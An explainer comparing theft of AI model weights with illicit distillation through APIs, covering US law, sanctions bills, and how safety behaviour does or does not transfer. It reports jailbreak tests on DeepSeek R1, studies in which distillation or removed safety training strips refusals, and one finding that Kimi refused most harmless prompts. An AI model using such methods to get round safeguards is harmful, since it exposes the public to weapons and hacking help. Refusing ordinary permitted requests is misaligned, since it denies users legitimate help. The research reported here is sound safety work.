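| Trade secrets | Strong | Untested; best for hidden reasoning | Very weak, because the answers are public |
| Computer fraud | Strong against intruders, weaker against staff with access | Strong for stolen keys and evaded bans, otherwise uncertain | None |
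| Copyright | Uncertain | Weak | Weak |

Buying transcripts from a reseller falls between the last two columns, because the buyer has not dealt with the developer but may know that the seller got the transcripts dishonestly.

"Theft" is therefore a fair description of copying the weights, and of taking other people's card numbers and API keys. "Fraud" is more accurate for buying answers under a false name, because the wrong is the deception used to get access. A court might accept "theft" for copying a model's hidden reasoning, but apparently none has had to decide yet.

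### Free-riding and hypocrisy

People who call distillation theft are usually making a moral point as well as a legal one. They object to the dishonesty of using false accounts, which few people defend, and to free-riding. Just Security argues that American developers will struggle to earn back the cost of training if a competitor copies a model's abilities and gives the result away. In an interview, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, put the follower's cost at 5 to 10 per cent of the leader's but did not explain the estimate (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

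Courts have sometimes treated free-riding as a wrong in itself. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency that rewrote the Associated Press's war reports and sold them as its own. The Court compared this to reaping where one has not sown. Later courts confined that idea to narrow circumstances, because much ordinary competition depends on imitation. Once a patent expires, for example, makers of generic medicines profit from research they did not pay for. So a complaint of free-riding needs something else to support it, such as deception or a specific right that the copyist violated.

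The obvious reply is that American developers took other people's work too. Johnson notes that they face multiple lawsuits from media organisations, artists and other creators. The usual example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. In June 2025, before that settlement, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and needed no permission, but he objected to Anthropic's having downloaded millions of pirated copies to build a library. The settlement was for how Anthropic obtained the books, not for training on them.

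The same distinction applies to the dispute over Claude's answers. If learning from a book without the author's consent is acceptable, it is hard to call learning from Claude's answers theft. Anthropic can still object to false accounts and stolen cards, just as the authors objected to piracy. A developer that wants to be consistent should therefore object only to how its competitors got the answers.

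One of Just Security's replies to the charge of hypocrisy is that the Chinese companies deliberately evaded restrictions through tens of thousands of false accounts. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because Just Security itself accepts that American developers may often have broken websites' terms when they collected text. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's software kept collecting posts after the company said it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims.

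Another reply is that authors can sue American developers in American courts, whereas Anthropic has little hope of enforcing a judgment against Moonshot. That is a good reason for the government to step in, but it does not make the copying worse. Just Security mainly argues that the case for action rests on keeping American capabilities out of the Chinese military, not on the innocence of American companies. A reader can accept this argument without calling distillation theft.

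### Chinese and open-source objections

China's government rejected the accusations. On 24 April, after the White House first made them, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "groundless" and told the United States to stop trying to contain Chinese technology, as Chen and Zhang reported. In September, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. In the reported remarks, neither spokesman addressed the specific models and methods that the agencies described. None of the six companies answered requests for comment from The Next Web or other reporters.

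Tian Feng, the former SenseTime dean who accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder, also called for global rules to separate "legitimate technological innovation from malicious infringement". He seems to accept that some distillation could be infringement. His suspicion about motives has some basis. The agencies named only Chinese companies, although Elon Musk had testified in April that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. American developers also gain commercially if customers become afraid to use cheap Chinese models, though that interest doesn't make the accusations false.

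People who work on open models worry that measures against distillation will also catch ordinary research. Open projects constantly train their models on answers from one another's models. Johnson points out that any official definition will have to distinguish attacks from this kind of sharing, which has driven much of the field's progress. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, recommends punishing conduct such as the use of fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of access controls, rather than distillation itself.

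Sanctions would also cause problems for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. These companies obtained the weights legally, but might not be able to pay a sanctioned developer for hosting or support. Just Security suggests licences and transition periods to limit the damage. These would help with payments and contracts, but could not remove abilities that other models have already learned from a copied model. Just Security cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which found that abilities taken by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through open releases, where sanctions on named companies cannot easily reach them.

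Open release also raises a safety objection, because a distilled model may acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. This matters, but it applies to any capable open-weight model with weak safeguards, whether or not its developer copied another model.

### The White House memorandum and the bill in Congress

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum signed by Kratsios. He promised to share information about campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to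 steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out that President Trump was about to visit Beijing in search of economic concessions. That may explain why the memorandum threatened no specific penalty.

Congress was considering a firmer measure, the US House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced as H.R. 8283 on 15 April. Despite its title, the bill defines the offence as a "model extraction attack" rather than theft. Such an attack means extracting a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the model's answers.

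Any one of the three is enough, so a customer who used a real name and paid in full could still commit the offence by breaking the developer's terms. Because the developer writes those terms, it would in effect write part of the offence. Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and pattern, or from how well they matched another model's development. A British or French company that broke the rule could become an "entity of concern", but an American one could not, so the bill would not cover xAI. The definition may also miss companies that buy transcripts, because it refers to "querying" and they send no queries.

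Under the bill as introduced, the government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish their names. The president could then freeze their American property but would not have to. Just Security defends that discretion because a sanction the president can withhold is useful in bargaining. By day 210, officials would decide whether to add companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. They could consider only attacks made after the assessment was complete, so if it took the full 180 days, that first decision would cover just 30 days of conduct. The blacklist would therefore serve as a warning to stop. The property freeze, which is the heavier sanction, could be imposed for earlier attacks.

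The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million by 2031. In June, its supporters tried to attach it to a larger bill through an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), and the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) asked Congress to pass it together with four bills on chips and computing. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged it to act.

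In October, Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them. The bill covers attackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would not punish anyone, but an agreed definition would be useful because the existing ones differ so much.

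### Blacklisting, sanctions and chips

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have penalised any company for distillation itself. It came closest with DeepSeek, though officials' stated case was that the company had supported China's military and intelligence services. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list, and licences are hard to get. The administration then held off on listing the companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

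Just Security had proposed blacklisting as the first of three steps. The second was a new sanctions programme that could cut companies off from American cloud computing and punish individual researchers and proxy operators. In the third, the president would block all dealings with the laboratories, but only if the copying continued. Just Security warned that China might retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs. The decision to hold off on blacklisting DeepSeek suggests that the risk of a wider dispute is enough to prevent even the first step.

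Blacklisting might not achieve much. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and in 2026 Anthropic and the three agencies accused it of large-scale distillation. The list restricts what American companies may sell to Zhipu, but a company that gets a model's answers through a proxy service is already evading restrictions.

On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, for taking part in trade-secret theft or benefiting from it. They included the start-up he had founded and one of its investors. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reports that a judge had dismissed Ding's economic espionage charges after the jury's verdict and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department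 was appealing. The sanctions were not aimed at distillation, and the government could impose them because Ding took internal documents. To use trade-secret sanctions in the same way against DeepSeek or Moonshot, it would have to win the untested argument that collecting a model's outputs can count as trade-secret theft.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List. It cited the risk that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would fight the listing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. The department did not cite Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba copied Claude as a reason for the listing.

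Congress also moved faster on chips. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott approved adding three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it contained three measures on chips. H.R. 8283 is evidently not one of the three, though it may appear elsewhere in the bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long.

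## Weight theft and distillation compared

American law is much clearer about taking a weights file than about buying a model's answers under a false name. The two methods also differ in who can use them, what they yield and how a developer can respond. A defence against one can make the other more attractive.

### Point by point

| | Stealing the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copyist gets | The model itself | Training data for its own model |
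| How complete it is | Every ability, including any the developer has not noticed | Mainly the skills the copyist asked about, in part |
| Skill needed | Hacking, or a willing insider | A research team and a good base model |
| Money needed | Almost nothing for an insider, up to $1 billion for a leading state | Probably a few million dollars for the largest known campaign |
| How the developer can notice | Logs, unusual outgoing data, or the model turning up elsewhere | Patterns in requests and account details |
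| Stopping it midway | Usually saves the model | The copyist keeps what it has collected |
| Models exposed | All, including unreleased ones | Those the copyist can send requests to |
| Computing power afterwards | Enough to run the model | Enough to train and run a model |
| How it ages | The file stays as it was on the day of the theft | The data can train several later models |

The two routes suit different people because they require different amounts of skill and computing power. A criminal gang with Claude's weights could rent chips and start using the model, but its only use for ten million of Claude's answers would be to resell them. Moonshot can make good use of the answers, and it has much more to lose than the gang if it is caught running a stolen model.

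Running a stolen model takes few chips. Weights that fill three terabytes would fit on 17 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which hold about 180 gigabytes each. A thief would need a few more for working memory, and thousands more to serve the public.

A copyist who distils needs a base model first, and that is where most of the computing power goes. Suppose Alibaba trained a model like DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion weights at a time, on all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it, at 1,000 word fragments each. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and fragment, this would take

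$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(151\times10^{9})\approx3.4\times10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

That is some 27,000 chip hours, or about 1 per cent of V3's main training run. Long programming sessions would need more chip hours. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale copying requires advanced chips. The project as a whole does require them, but the copying itself hardly does.

Interrupting weight theft is more effective than interrupting distillation. A thief cut off after one hour of a 22-hour download has less than 5 per cent of the file and cannot run the model. In the s1 distillation experiment, less than 2 per cent of the data, picked at random, gave more than a third of the gain from using all of it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's first campaign while it was running, but MiniMax still launched the finished model.

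Keeping a model off the market protects it from most distillation, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. Employees and anyone else who gains access, as the forum group did with Mythos Preview, can still save its answers for distillation. But an outsider who wants a model that only the developer's staff can use has to steal the weights.

A stolen model loses its value sooner for a developer that is already close behind. Fable 5's weights would have put Moonshot only about four months ahead of Kimi K3, while a developer 26 points behind on Epoch AI's index would have gained almost two years. Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude's transcripts in three successive versions of Qwen suggests that distilled data can be useful for more than one model. But the data also becomes outdated as better teachers appear. When the s1 researchers replaced Gemini's traces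 with those of a stronger teacher, their student model improved. Stolen weights can also be used to build later models, if the thief has a research team capable of training them further.

### How a defence against one route affects the other

Suppose a competitor values a rival's weights at *W* and the data it could get by distillation at *D*. An attempt to steal the weights costs $C_W$ and succeeds with probability *s*, while distillation costs $C_D$. Leaving penalties aside, theft is the better choice when

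$$sW-C_W>D-C_D$$

In an invented example, a model's weights are worth $200 million to a competitor, and an attempt to steal them costs $10 million. The data for distillation is worth $30 million and costs $5 million to collect. If theft has a 40 per cent chance of success, it is worth $70 million on average after costs, against $25 million for distillation. Better security that cuts the chance to 10 per cent reduces the value of theft to $10 million, and the competitor distils instead. If the developer then hides the model's reasoning traces and checks users' identities, reducing the value of the data to $10 million, distillation is worth only $5 million and theft is again the better choice.

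A developer that protects only its API against distillation may therefore make its weights a more attractive target. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their models harder to distil in 2026, while the hardware for the highest level of weight security was still years away. However, this comparison leaves out other factors that affect an attacker's choice. A competitor can try both methods, or may never consider stealing weights because it fears prison or the loss of its foreign customers. An intelligence agency is less constrained by such risks, and may want the whole model for its own use however cheap distillation becomes.

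The public record is consistent with distillation being easier than stealing weights. No theft of a closed frontier model's weights has been confirmed, though a careful thief might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it described in September.

Stolen weights would remove obstacles to distillation, because the thief could read the teacher's full probabilities and raw reasoning and would have no accounts for anyone to ban. If each server generated 10,000 word fragments a second, ten servers could match the output of Alibaba's three-month campaign in about two and a half weeks.

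The thief could then release the student and keep the stolen file secret. To an outsider, the student would look like any other model distilled through an API. The developer might become suspicious if its records showed too few requests to explain the resemblance, but it could hardly be sure because so much traffic passes through resellers.

### Safeguards after a theft

The safety argument against both weight theft and distillation is that they spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is close to certain for stolen weights, partly because the weights contain only some of the safeguards. They include the effects of training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but not the separate filters that developers run on their servers.

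Someone who took only a model's weights would not get the filters that its developer runs separately, and many of a model's refusals can come from those filters. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave models 398 biology prompts that a model open to the public should not answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of them at first and 73.5 per cent when they repeated the test in July. Filters in Google's API produced none of the refusals in the first run and nearly all of them in the second. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that 99.8 per cent of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that a filter produced them too.

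Stolen weights would still contain the refusals trained into them, but a thief could remove these, as anyone can with an open-weight model. In a test published in 2026 by CTC at West Point, the US Military Academy's counter-terrorism centre, two open-weight models without their safety training complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests for help with terrorism.

### Safeguards after distillation

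In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September it was saying that the safeguards "do not transfer", a stronger claim that fits the experiments less well.

A student model trained by distillation is likely to refuse fewer harmful requests than its teacher. The student learns to refuse from examples of refusals, but someone copying a model for its programming or medical skill has little reason to ask it for weapons advice. If the teacher does refuse a request, the person copying it will probably discard that answer as a failure.

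In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a specialised medical model. For about $12, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 25,000 of the answers, all harmless. They then gave the original Llama and the retrained one 50 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, bioterrorism and forged prescriptions. Of the original model's replies, 46 per cent were unsafe, compared with 86 per cent of the retrained model's.

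However, the teacher gave unsafe replies to 66 per cent of the prompts, a higher rate than Llama's before training. The student may have learned some of its unsafe behaviour from the teacher, but it can't have learned all of it that way, because its rate ended up 20 percentage points higher than the teacher's. Training only on helpful answers seems to have weakened the safety behaviour Llama already had.

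*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same decline in safety in several model families. Distillation on harmless tasks made the student models more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the standard text wrapped around each training prompt made the effect stronger. Both experiments trained only a small set of added weights, so neither reproduces what a company like Alibaba would do.

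Distillation can weaken some kinds of good behaviour and improve others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model agreed with stereotypes about twice as often as comparable models without that training (10.5 against 4.9 per cent on neutral prompts). But they were much better at protecting private information, leaking it 5 per cent of the time in one test, compared with 22 per cent for the others.

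Someone distilling from stolen weights has the teacher's output probabilities as well as its text, and could end up with a more faithful copy of its good and bad habits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gave teachers a hidden habit of refusing whenever a certain trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of the habit, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could pick up much more. General ability transferred either way. Refusing dangerous requests also happens only under particular conditions, so it may be among the behaviours that transfer worst through text.

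### Tests of DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and GLM models

Tests of the Chinese models themselves mostly found weak safeguards. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, on DeepSeek's R1. R1 blocked none of them, according to Fortune (2025). Fifty is a small sample, but even a model that blocked 6 per cent of such prompts would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of blocking none of the 50.

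In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. With a common jailbreak, R1 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters in DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

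Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. The American models had their developers' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 had none, so the comparison is a fair measure of what a user can get but exaggerates the difference in training.

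Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated company network.

*BioTIER* allows the widest comparison because it covers 52 models from ten developers. Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times, and three other models judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, but not whether the information was correct. The last column of the table shows whether Anthropic or the US agencies have accused the developer of illicit distillation.

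| Model | Risky biology prompts refused | Developer accused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | No |
| Grok 4.20 (first run) | 80.2% | No |
| GPT-5.5 (first run) | 67.2% | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47.1% | No |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 30–50% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.4% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Under 30% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% | No |
| Mistral's three models | 9–10% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Yes |

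A different set of prompts can reverse a model's place in such a list. Weidener and colleagues asked 19 models for help with protein design, using 141 prompts that ranged from harmless to risky. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused 0.6 per cent. Kimi refused 91.5 per cent of the time even on the harmless prompts. The researchers reached some models through intermediaries, so a host's filter might explain Kimi's result. They also found that a developer's region did not predict how often its models refused.

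### Whether weak safeguards are a sign of copying

One reply to the safety argument is that a developer can add its own safeguards, whatever data it started from. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a way to do this by distillation. It uses a teacher model that refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests, to train student models that learn its caution about dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

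Some of the developers accused of copying seem to have added safeguards. In the terrorism test of 27 models, only Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked as safer than MiniMax. Elon Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, yet Grok 4.20 refused more of the *BioTIER* prompts than GPT-5.5 did. Nobody has said which Grok models the copying helped, however. Chinese developers can also restrict their models when they want to. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese and repeated about 26 per cent of the Communist Party talking points it was tested on, compared with 7 per cent in English.

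Weak safeguards are also common among developers whom neither Anthropic nor the agencies have accused. Mistral's models refused only about a tenth of the *BioTIER* prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer prompts than GLM-5.2 did, because Anthropic reserves its strongest protections for its more capable models. A low refusal rate reflects what a developer chose to prioritize, and is very weak evidence of where its training data came from.

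Anthropic's statement in February that protections could be "stripped out entirely" is slightly inaccurate about distillation, because the student model never had Claude's safeguards. The main concern is that copying makes a model more capable without making its developer more careful. If the developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3 eleven days after unveiling it, even good safeguards offer limited protection because other people can remove them. K3 is too big for a home computer, but a company in a country with lax rules could sell access to an altered version.

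### Dangerous abilities from harmless data

How much harm a distilled model could do depends on which abilities it gains. Anthropic reports that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges. It explains that reasoning helps with nearly every task, so a student that reasons better about ordinary software may also reason better about attacking it. Anthropic has published no figures for this finding.

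*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) discusses a stranger possibility, "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, saw it only when the student and teacher started from the same base model. Qwen and Kimi have different base models from Claude, so Anthropic's simpler explanation is more likely for them.

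Kimi K3 offers a rough test of whether hacking ability simply follows general ability. If it does, K3 should have been close to the American leaders at hacking, since it was only about four months behind them overall. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest American models did so about 20 times. K3 was still dangerous enough to complete the network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

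Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills also suggests that a company distilling a model has to request dangerous skills directly to copy them well. According to Anthropic, Zhipu built its own challenges from public lists of software flaws, which it probably wouldn't have done if ordinary programming data had been enough. Some dangerous skill probably does come with better reasoning, but filters can catch many of the requests needed to get the rest, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the skill without making any requests.

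### How safety frameworks treat distillation

Developers' safety frameworks have mostly treated the theft of weights as the main security failure to prevent. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger security once a model might help people make biological or chemical weapons, and described that security as protection against theft of the weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also linked dangerous abilities to RAND's levels of protection for weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. Its list of critical safety incidents includes weight theft that results in death or injury, but has no equivalent for copying through an API.

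Anthropic's September report separates distillation from weight theft and classifies it as one of seven kinds of misuse, alongside scams, influence operations and surveillance. Anthropic's team that investigates abusive accounts handles it. Unusually, RAND's 2024 study counts distillation among the attacks on weights.

It makes sense to treat weight theft and distillation separately, because having the weights is all or nothing, while every customer who saves an answer has a little training data, and no company could promise to prevent that. But the usual reason for guarding weights is that a thief could use a dangerous model without its safeguards. If Anthropic is right that distillation can also produce dangerous abilities without safeguards, a framework that covers only stolen weights omits a smaller version of the same harm.

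A developer could measure the difference by distilling its own model with as many exchanges as a real campaign collected, then testing whether the student model reached the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger security for the weights. Anthropic has not said how the student models in its own research compared with that level.
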